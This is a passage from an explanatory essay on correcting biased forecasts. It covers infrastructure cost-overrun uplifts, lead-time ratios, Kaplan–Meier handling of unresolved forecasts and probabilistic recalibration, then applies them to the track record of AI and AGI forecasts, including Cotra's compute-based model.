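The two sides also disagree about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and the complexity of projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, so the large excess of underestimates must come from optimism or deliberate underestimation. They have interviews in which planners admit to underestimating deliberately. But selection can produce the same pattern. If governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, they will pick many whose estimates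 happen to be too low, even if estimates are right on average. The cause matters for an uplift because it affects whether the bias will last. Better training might correct optimism, but it would not stop governments from choosing projects that look cheap.

### Did the uplifts work?

De Reyck and colleagues broadly endorsed the 2020 update but asked for a missing test, in which the analysts would hold back some projects, calculate uplifts from the rest, and count how many of the held-back projects would have stayed within budget. The reviewers also wanted better support for the claim that 20 to 30 past projects are enough. The true chance of staying within an 80% budget has a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points with 20 projects, 6 with 46 and 2 with 355, according to the formula for the coverage of ranked errors, which assumes that the projects are independent and the new one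 resembles them. The reviewers doubted that the update's figures suit small projects, because most projects in the database are large and complex.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines the results of Britain's adoption of the method, using 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. On average they exceeded their budgets by 5%, compared with 38% in a 2002 review of earlier public projects. 62% of the projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. If the true rate were 50%, a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten.

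Differences in the types of project and in how overruns were measured, rather than better forecasting, may explain most of the fall from 38% to 5%. The 2002 review covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 projects are roads. Flyvbjerg noted that the review often measured overruns from an earlier stage of planning, which makes them larger. Park's budgets also include contingencies, and a bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the final cost stays the same.

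A rough calculation suggests that the larger budgets could account for the whole improvement on roads. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives an average overrun of 20.4% for roads. If planners had added the 2004 road uplift of 15% to those estimates, the average overrun would have been 1.204/1.15 − 1, or 4.7%. Park's British road projects also overran by 4.7% on average, though with only 35 projects, such a close match is partly luck.

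The uplift seems to have corrected the bias without making individual projects more predictable. The standard deviation of road overruns in Park's data is 40 percentage points, compared with 30 in Flyvbjerg's earlier figures, and one project exceeded its budget by 176%.

Park also compared Britain with the United States, where planners used risk simulations and aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget. Only 53% of 68 American projects did. After Park raised the British budgets to the same 70% level, the British projects came in 5% under budget on average, while the American projects ran 8% over, a statistically significant difference. For roads alone, the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The comparison favours the outside view, but the two countries differ in other ways besides their forecasting methods.

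### When planners expect the uplift

Past overruns come from planners who did not expect anyone to correct their estimates, and planners who do expect it may behave differently. A promoter who thinks the government will pay no more than £300 million, and who knows that officials will add 57%, can submit an estimate of £191 million. If many promoters did this, projects would exceed their uplifted budgets more often than intended, but there is no sign of that in Park's British results.

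Managers may also spend the extra money. Flyvbjerg mentions a saying in the construction business that reserves get spent because they are there. Suppose a railway estimated at £300 million would have cost £330 million, but its managers have a budget of £420 million and spend all of it. The overrun on the original estimate rises from 10% to 40%. When the project joins the reference class, it raises the next uplift.

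This problem is hard to detect because projects that spend up to their budgets still count as successes. Half of Park's British projects finished at least 4.8% below budget, so their managers did not spend every reserve. But nobody knows how much less they would have spent with smaller budgets.

Flyvbjerg's remedies are to make local authorities pay part of any overrun and to have independent experts check the estimates. A funder can also withhold part of the money from the project's managers. With the 2020 uplifts, a railway estimated at £300 million needs £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £480 million for an 80% chance. The funder might give the project director £357 million and hold back the other £123 million.

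## Measuring errors in forecasts of dates

In the 2020 transport data, the median railway took 20% longer to open than planned, or 1.2 times the planned time. The same kind of ratio works for a forecast of any event:

lead-time ratio = actual time until the event / forecast time until the event

The *lead-time ratio* is the actual time until an event divided by the predicted time, both measured from the day of the forecast. If someone predicts in 2020 that an event will happen in 2030 and it happens in 2026, the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. A ratio below 1 means that the event came earlier than predicted. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the median is usually taken as the predicted date.

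To get an interval for a new forecast, the analyst multiplies the forecast time until the event by quantiles of the past ratios. If the 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.5 and 2, an event forecast for 20 years from now gets an 80% interval of 10 to 40 years.

### Why a ratio suits dates

Errors measured in years do not carry over well from one forecast to another. Suppose an event forecast for 40 years ahead arrived after 30. Subtracting that ten-year error from a new five-year forecast would put the event in the past. Multiplying the new forecast by the ratio of actual to predicted time, 0.75, would put the event just under four years away.

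Measuring errors as ratios assumes that they grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offers some support for this. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population. A forecast normally counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast time, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for forecasts of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

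If errors in years did not grow with the horizon, the longer forecasts should have done much better under this rule. Assuming normally distributed errors with no bias, a 34% success rate at ten years would imply about 73% at 25 years, or about 51% if errors grew with the square root of the horizon, as in a random walk. But there were only 47 ten-year forecasts, and the failures include events that had not happened at all. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, did find that accuracy depended on the horizon. Proportional errors are a reasonable default, but it is safer to take ratios from forecasts of similar length to the new one.

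Very short forecasts distort the ratio of actual to predicted time the most. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that a leading AI company would reach a value of $500 billion that June. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), OpenAI reached that value in October. The forecast was only about four months off, but it looked just two months ahead, so the ratio is about 3. Applied to a 20-year forecast, that ratio would give 60 years.

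### Turning an error in level into an error in time

Many forecasts predict the level of a series, such as a test score or a price, at a certain date instead of predicting when an event will happen. An analyst can still calculate a lead-time ratio from them by treating the moment when the series reaches the predicted level as the event.

Suppose a forecaster expects a test score of 40 to rise by 10 points a year and reach 90 in year five. If it reaches 90 in year two, the ratio of actual to forecast time is 2/5, or 0.4. The forecast for year two was 60, so the error in level was 30 points, or three years of expected progress.

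On a graph, the error in level is the vertical gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the error in time is the horizontal gap. *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016) notes that people who model rivers routinely check vertical errors but rarely horizontal ones. Economists have an idea similar to the horizontal error, called *time distance*. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) uses it to compare series at a given level, and *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models* (Granger and Jeon, 2003) applies it to forecasts.

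The conversion depends on how steep the forecast was. Another forecaster might also have expected 60 in year two, but with a rise of 20 points a year. That forecast would have reached 90 after three and a half years, so the ratio is 2/3.5, or 0.57, even though the level error in year two is still 30 points. An analyst who knows only the forecast and actual scores for year two can't tell these cases apart.

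If the forecast and the outcome both grow at a constant percentage rate from the same starting level, the lead-time ratio is the same at every level. For example, a quantity that was forecast to double every 12 months but doubles every 8 will reach each level in two-thirds of the forecast time. AI Futures Project calls the inverse of this ratio the pace of progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put AI progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which corresponds to lead-time ratios of about 1.1 to 1.4.

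A wrong estimate of the starting level distorts the measured error in a forecast's dates. Lifland and colleagues later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when their scenario began. Part of the apparent delay on that measure therefore comes from overestimating the speedup in early 2025, and stretching the rest of the scenario to match the whole delay would count that mistake as slow progress.

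A ratio may also be incomplete. If the test score is still below 90 at the end of year five, the ratio is above 1, but nobody knows yet how far above.

### Forecasts that are still open

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that such a patient's survival time is *censored*, meaning that it is known only to be longer than the time observed. A forecast is censored in the same way until its event happens. If someone predicted in late 2016 that an event would happen in late 2036, and it hasn't happened by late 2026, half the forecast time has passed and the ratio is above 0.5.

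Every past forecast of AGI is censored because AGI has not arrived, so only a lower bound is known for the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. As of 2026, that ratio is above 2.5 for a forecast made in 1976 for 1996, and above 0.25 for one made in 2016 for 2056. An analyst can tell that the forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, but can't yet tell whether any of the open ones are too late, even if most of them turn out to be. Complete ratios have to come from forecasts of other events.

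Dropping the open forecasts and using only the resolved ones makes events look earlier than they are. A review of methods for epidemics, *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describes the same bias in a sample of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 31 March would be in the sample only if they died within five days, so the average time to death comes out too short. Likewise, a 30-year forecast made ten years ago can be among the resolved cases only if its event happened within the first third of the forecast time.

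Mullins found that events came before the forecast date about as often as after it. But an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast, so comparing dates leaves out some of the forecasts that were too early by the widest margin.

Dillon's early review of AI questions on Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, found 41 that asked for a date (*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*). Seven had resolved, six of them early, which suggested that forecasters had expected AI to progress too slowly. Dillon suspected a selection effect and looked at the open questions too. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the review. Their probabilities implied that roughly seven of the 11 would have happened, but only four had. Counting the open questions therefore reversed the apparent direction of the error,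 though 11 questions are few and the status of one was disputed.

### The Kaplan–Meier method

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method in 1958 that uses each censored case until observation ends. For forecasts, it estimates the share of events that have not yet happened at each lead-time ratio.

The analyst sorts the ratios from lowest to highest and stops at each one where an event happened. There the analyst counts the forecasts known to have got that far without their event happening earlier (n), and the events that happened at exactly that ratio (d). The share still waiting then becomes

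new share = old share × (1 − d/n)

Suppose five resolved forecasts have ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25, and three open forecasts have ratios above 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. The median of the resolved ratios is 0.5. The table also includes the open forecasts.

| Ratio | Forecasts that got this far, n | Events here, d | Fraction that continue | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 86% |
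| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 38% |
| 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 19% |

The count at 0.3 is seven rather than eight because the forecast that is open at 0.25 has not reached 0.3. The count at 0.5 includes the forecast that is open at exactly 0.5, following the usual convention for ties, as in *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay*. That forecast then drops out, so only three are left at 0.8.

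The median is the ratio at which the share still waiting first falls to 50% or below, which is 0.8 here. A new forecast of 20 years therefore gets a median of 16 years. The resolved cases alone would give a median of 10 years.

The method treats an open forecast as an average of the forecasts that lasted longer than it has, so we can get the same answer by redistributing weights. Each of the eight forecasts starts with a weight of 1/8. We split the weight of the forecast open at 0.25 equally among the seven that lasted longer, which raises each of them to 1/7. We then split the 1/7 of the forecast open at 0.5 equally among the three that lasted longer than it, which raises each of those to 4/21, or 19%.

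The share of cases still waiting never falls below 19%, so the data give a 10% quantile (0.3) but no 90% quantile. An 80% interval for the 20-year forecast therefore starts at six years and has no upper limit. Using only the resolved cases would have suggested a limit of 25 years. To get a finite upper limit, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution, and the limit depends heavily on that assumption.

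Eight forecasts are also too few to estimate the median precisely. The 57% at a ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of about 19 percentage points by the standard formula. A true median of 0.5 or 1.25 would be compatible with this record.

### When an open forecast is a clue

The method assumes that knowing a forecast is still open gives no information about its final ratio beyond the lower limit. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains the same assumption for patients: those who leave a study have the same future risk as those who stay. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who withdraw because their condition is worsening. If researchers assume these patients have the same risk as those who stay, they overestimate survival.

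With forecasts, the assumption can fail because long forecasts stay open longest. Suppose half the forecasts were for five years ahead and half for 30. The five-year events all take four years, a ratio of 0.8, and the 30-year events will all take 60 years, a ratio of 2. After ten years, all the short forecasts have resolved, and all the long ones are still open at a ratio of 0.33. The Kaplan–Meier method drops the long forecasts after 0.33, so only short ones are left at 0.8, and it estimates that every event happens by then. In fact, half of the events take twice as long as forecast. Separating short and long forecasts would reveal the problem, but it would not supply the missing ratios.

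Some questions also stay open because the event is harder to achieve than anyone thought, or because people have lost interest in it. If a website deletes questions that look hopeless, the dates predicted in the remaining forecasts will look too late. A question can also stay open after its event has happened. The author of many overdue AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that up to 40 of them would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this had not happened.

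An analyst can check how much the assumption matters by calculating the median in the two extreme cases. If the three open events in the example all happened tomorrow, the median of the eight ratios would be 0.5. If none of them ever happened, the median would lie between 0.8 and 1.25, with a midpoint of about 1.0. The method's answer of 0.8 falls within the range set by these cases, and I would report the whole range alongside it.

 

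The questions people choose to score are not a random sample either. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that, for AI, short-term predictions are more likely to be recorded and optimists are more likely to become experts.

### Recalibrating a whole distribution

A lead-time ratio uses only one date from each forecast. Forecasts of "2040, give or take two years" and "2040, give or take twenty" therefore get the same ratio, even if the event happens in 2050, which is outside the first range but within the second. If past forecasters gave full probability distributions, the analyst can account for their stated uncertainty.

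For each past forecast, the analyst records the probability it gave to the event happening by the date it actually happened. If a forecast gave the event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2032 and it happened then, the value is 30%. Statisticians call this the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the forecasts are right, the values are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A tenth of events should happen before the date by which the forecast gave them a 10% chance of happening, a tenth between the 10% and 20% dates, and so on.

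The table shows four made-up records of 20 forecasts each, with the values sorted into five equal bands.

| Past forecasts | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Too narrow | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Too wide | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Too late | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the forecasts are too narrow, a histogram of the values is tall at both ends and low in the middle, because many events happened earlier or later than forecasters thought likely. If the forecasts are too late, the histogram slopes down from left to right, because many events happened when the forecasts still gave them little chance of having happened. A forecaster who always issues the long-run average distribution will also get an even histogram, so such a histogram does not prove that forecasts are useful.

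To correct a new forecast, the analyst passes its probabilities through the distribution of the old values. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, write this as

F\*(t) = G(F(t))

Here F(t) is the probability that the new forecast gives to the event happening by time t, and G(p) is the share of past values at or below p. In the record of forecasts that were too narrow, seven of the 20 values were at or below 20%, so a stated 20% becomes 35%.

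| New forecast | Corrected, if past forecasts were too narrow | Corrected, if they were too late |
|---|---|---|
| 20% within 5 years | 35% | 45% |
| 40% within 9 years | 45% | 70% |
| 60% within 15 years | 55% | 85% |
| 80% within 30 years | 65% | 95% |

Adjusting the forecast with either record raises the probability that the event happens within five years. The probability that it takes more than 30 years rises from 20% to 35% with the narrow record but falls to 5% with the late one.

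### Separating late from narrow

Real records usually show both faults. One way to separate them is to convert each value into its position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, five past values of 2%, 10%, 25%, 60% and 95% would become −2.05, −1.28, −0.67, 0.25 and 1.64. If the forecasts were right, such positions would average 0 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 1.

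Here the average m is −0.42, so the events tended to come early relative to the forecasts. The standard deviation s is 1.43, so they were also about 43% more scattered than the forecasts allowed. With z as the position of the new forecast's probability and Φ as the function that turns positions back into probabilities, the correction is

corrected probability = Φ((z − m)/s)

Setting m to zero removes the bias and keeps the widening, just as centring does for ordinary errors.

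| New forecast | Bias kept | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 19% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% | 81% |

Five values are too few to justify keeping the bias, because their average has a standard error of about 0.64, which is larger than the average.

### Open forecasts and short records

This approach can also include open forecasts. If a forecast gave the event a 40% chance of having happened by today and it hasn't happened, the final value will be above 40%. The Kaplan–Meier method can then estimate the distribution of the values. Its assumption is safer here than with ratios for testing whether the forecasts were right, because correct forecasts would have final values spread evenly between their lower limits and 100%, however long the forecasts were.

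If nobody has kept a list of the open forecasts, the analyst can use a version of the PIT restricted to an interval, which *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) defines. For each event that has happened, the analyst takes the probability the forecast gave to it happening on or before the date it did, then divides that by the probability the forecast gave to it happening by today. If these were 10% and 40%, the value is 25%. The values should again be spread evenly if the forecasts were right. They can show whether the events that happened came earlier than expected, but not whether too few events happened.

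Rumack and colleagues tested recalibration on 27 flu forecasters over nine US flu seasons. Because they thought a raw histogram might be unreliable with little data, they combined it with a smooth curve fitted to the values and with the option of leaving the forecasts unchanged. For flu levels one to four weeks ahead, the combination improved almost all the forecasters' scores. For targets that cover a whole season, including the weeks when the season starts and peaks, it improved the scores of only about three-quarters. This may be because each region has only one start and one peak per season, however many weekly forecasts people make.

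Rumack and colleagues also found that the kind of error a forecaster makes can change during a season. Some forecasters expected too little change from week to week, so their predictions were too low before the peak and too high after it. If an analyst pooled all those forecasts, the values would pile up at both ends and the forecasts would look too narrow, when in fact they had a bias that changed direction. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected each forecast using only forecasts from about the same point in other seasons, which works for flu because its seasons repeat.

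Recalibration also cannot add probability where the original forecast had none. If a forecast gives an event no chance of happening before 2035, the recalibrated forecast does too, no matter how often earlier forecasters were surprised. Multiplying the forecast time by past lead-time ratios does not have this limitation, so both methods are worth using when there is enough data.

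## The error record of AI forecasts

Correcting an AGI forecast by any of these methods requires a record of earlier AI forecasts and their outcomes. That record is patchy. The errors that can be fully measured come from forecasts of narrower events than AGI, such as a test score, a company's revenue or a win at chess. Most of those forecasts are less than five years old.

Several people and organisations have scored past AI forecasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded predictions that AI researchers made in 2016 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament held in 2022. In October 2026, Todd scored his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, experts and company leaders.

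The table combines their results with a few others. A forecast is marked "too early" if the event came later than forecast or is overdue, and "too late" if the event came sooner.

| Forecasters and date | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer is world chess champion by 1968 | 1997 | too early | 3.9 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | not yet | too early | above 3 |
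| AI researchers, 2016 | 32 milestones, most within ten years | 11 reached by 2023 | mixed | median 1.2 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems fit for a top journal by 2066 | by October 2026 | too late | 0.2 or less |
| AI researchers, summer 2022 | Five tasks, such as answering factual questions, in 4 to 10 years | about three months | too late | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | July 2025 | too late | unknown |
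| 421 respondents, around the end of 2024 | Three AI companies' revenue at $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | too late | 0.6 |
| Same | 62% on cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 82% | too late | 0.6 |
| Same | 60% on computer use (OSWorld) | 72.6% | too late | 0.7 |
| Same | 1.1 on machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.13 | close | 0.9 |
| Same | 40% on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40.7% | close | 1.0 |
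| Same | 88% on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.9% | too early | above 1 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Famous open mathematics problem solved around 2054 | September 2026 | too late | 0.06 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | not by September 2025 | too early | above 1 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Dated path of AI progress | 70% to 90% of that pace | too early | 1.1 to 1.4 |
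| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025 | too late | below 0.3 |
| Public panel, spring 2026 | AI does 3-hour software tasks with 80% success by end of 2026 | May 2026 | too late | below 0.1 |

The ratios for test scores assume that scores rose steadily from the day of the forecast. The 421 respondents expected the best Cybench score to rise from 35% to 62% in a year, and it rose to 82%. At a steady pace, it would have passed 62% after 27/47 of the year, so the ratio is about 0.6. The revenue ratio uses the same calculation on the logarithm of revenue, starting from Epoch AI's figure of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024.

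### Predictions whose dates have passed

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, until 1997. Simon wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

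These predictions are famous because they were wrong. They show that some leading researchers' forecasts were much too early, but they don't show what the whole field expected at the time.

### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016, 352 AI researchers answered a survey by Katja Grace about when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander judged their median dates to be about right. He counted six milestones that came sooner than forecast and six that came later or were overdue, although his list seems to include eight in the second group.

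AI had reached only 11 of the 32 milestones by the time he wrote. Using only resolved forecasts makes events look early, so the median lead-time ratio of 0.6 for those 11 does not by itself show that researchers expected much slower progress than they got. The next table applies the Kaplan–Meier method to all 32, counting in whole years from 2016.

| Ratio | Forecasts that got this far | Milestones reached here | Share still waiting |
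|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 4 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 11 | 2 | 64% |
| 1.1 | 8 | 1 | 56% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 38% |

The median doubles to 1.2. By 2023, progress on this list was, if anything, slightly slower than the researchers had predicted, but the estimate is rough because so few forecasts are left at that ratio.

Alexander's verdict has held up poorly for mathematics. The researchers' median date was 2066 for proving theorems that a top journal would publish, and 2051 for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. In 2023 both forecasts were still unresolved, at ratios of 0.2 or less. The Kaplan–Meier method drops such forecasts early and in effect assumes that they will turn out like the rest, but these two did not. By October 2026, as Todd recounts, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and a system that can do that can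 presumably also win the Putnam. These two forecasts were among the longest on the list and had the largest known errors, which a grading after seven years could not reveal.

Nine other milestones still open in 2023 had a median forecast date of 2026. They include a song that reaches the US Top 40 and a robot that beats the best human runners over five kilometres. Grading the list again now would test the forecasts much better than Alexander could.

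Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came before the median dates and none that came after. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five more.

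Some of this lopsidedness was inevitable, because the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could be overdue by 2023. The probabilities are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. If each of the 29 milestones still ahead in 2022 had a 10% chance of being reached within the first year, about three should have been reached, but six were. With independent milestones, six or more would be reached about one time in 16, but these were not independent, since a single product accounted for five of the six.

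Alexander explains the change between the surveys by saying that many researchers picked a number of years that sounded right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date typically moved only three years later, although six years had passed. A guess of "about six years" made in 2016 looked accurate when capable language models arrived around 2022, but the same guess made in 2022 looked badly wrong within months. The respondents may have reasoned the same way both times, so the small error in 2016 was a poor guide to the large error in 2022.

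### How much the wording matters

The surveys also covered human-level AI, where small changes in wording shifted the forecasts by decades. In 2016, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. The median date for machines that could do the same in every occupation was 2138, although Grace considered the two questions equivalent.

That gap of 77 years is far larger than any shift between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, with a 90% chance by 2075. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, gives a 2023 median of 2047 for a similar milestone. The forecast dates moved later and then earlier, but the surveys also used different definitions and respondents.

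Superforecasters were no more consistent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament they put a 20.5% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation of the economy. The definitions differ, but that probably doesn't explain why they gave a lower probability for a deadline twenty years later.

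Some of the scatter in forecast AGI dates comes from how the question is worded. When AGI arrives, the 2016 survey's error will depend heavily on which of its two answers the analyst scores.

### Forecasts from one to four years ahead

Forecasts of test scores have clearer outcomes. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and they were mostly surprised by how fast AI improved. Here are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

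| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000. The forecasters therefore did not underestimate technological progress in general, and an analyst who pooled their AI and climate forecasts would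 see large scatter and little bias.

The 421 respondents to the 2025 survey did better. Their medians were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. Most of them found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than most researchers expected.

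The FrontierMath result slightly overstates the respondents' forecasting accuracy. Late in December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Later respondents raised their forecasts a lot, so the group's accuracy depended on some of them answering after the announcement.

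The survey's largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was nearly twice that. Epoch AI points out that the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but this accounts for only a small part of the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern as well, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

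Todd scored his own forecasts over the following year and found a stronger lean toward underestimating AI progress. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters. He predicted that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it was at 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that date. Three of his five forecasts landed within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

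One reason he gives is that AI progress sped up after 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That would normally be sensible, because many sudden accelerations fade, but this one didn't. He also had not appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The panel's own results support the same conclusion. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the longest software tasks, measured by the time skilled humans need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such scores jump whenever a company releases a strong model, so a ratio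 below 0.1 reflects the timing of one release more than the rate of progress.

Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. More than a thousand researchers, all with papers at leading conferences, expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

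Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

People who run AI companies have tended instead to expect progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 1 to 3. By his scoring, they were still among the most accurate groups.

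### Cotra's forecast and its inputs

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published the best-known AGI forecast of its time. She estimated when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, and that transformative AI becomes possible once someone can afford a large enough training run.

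Cotra estimated how much computing power would be needed from comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation performed by evolution. She then projected how fast the affordable amount would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper, and algorithms became more efficient. The time until enough is affordable is roughly the gap between the two amounts divided by the rate of growth. Hadshar reports that Cotra put the probability of enough computing power being available at about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

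The premises have proved much more accurate than the date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would keep improving AI and that companies would build giant data centres. But *effective* computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023, had expected about 3.6-fold.

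Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled every year instead of rising by the 30% Cotra had assumed. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a lower rate because she thought this one would overstate progress on harder problems. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard problems, where there is more left to gain. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

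A simplified version of the model shows how much the growth rate mattered. If growth is constant, the time needed to close a fixed gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the growth rate. Suppose growth of 3.6-fold a year gives a date of 2053.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective computing power, per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 2053 |
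| 68% a year, as in the image study | 4.7-fold | 2048 |
| 200% a year, as happened | 8.3-fold | 2040 |
| 200%, with the other inputs corrected too | 10.7-fold | 2038 |

The real models are more complicated, since growth can slow down later and Davidson's version lets AI speed up its own development. Correcting the inputs moves Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

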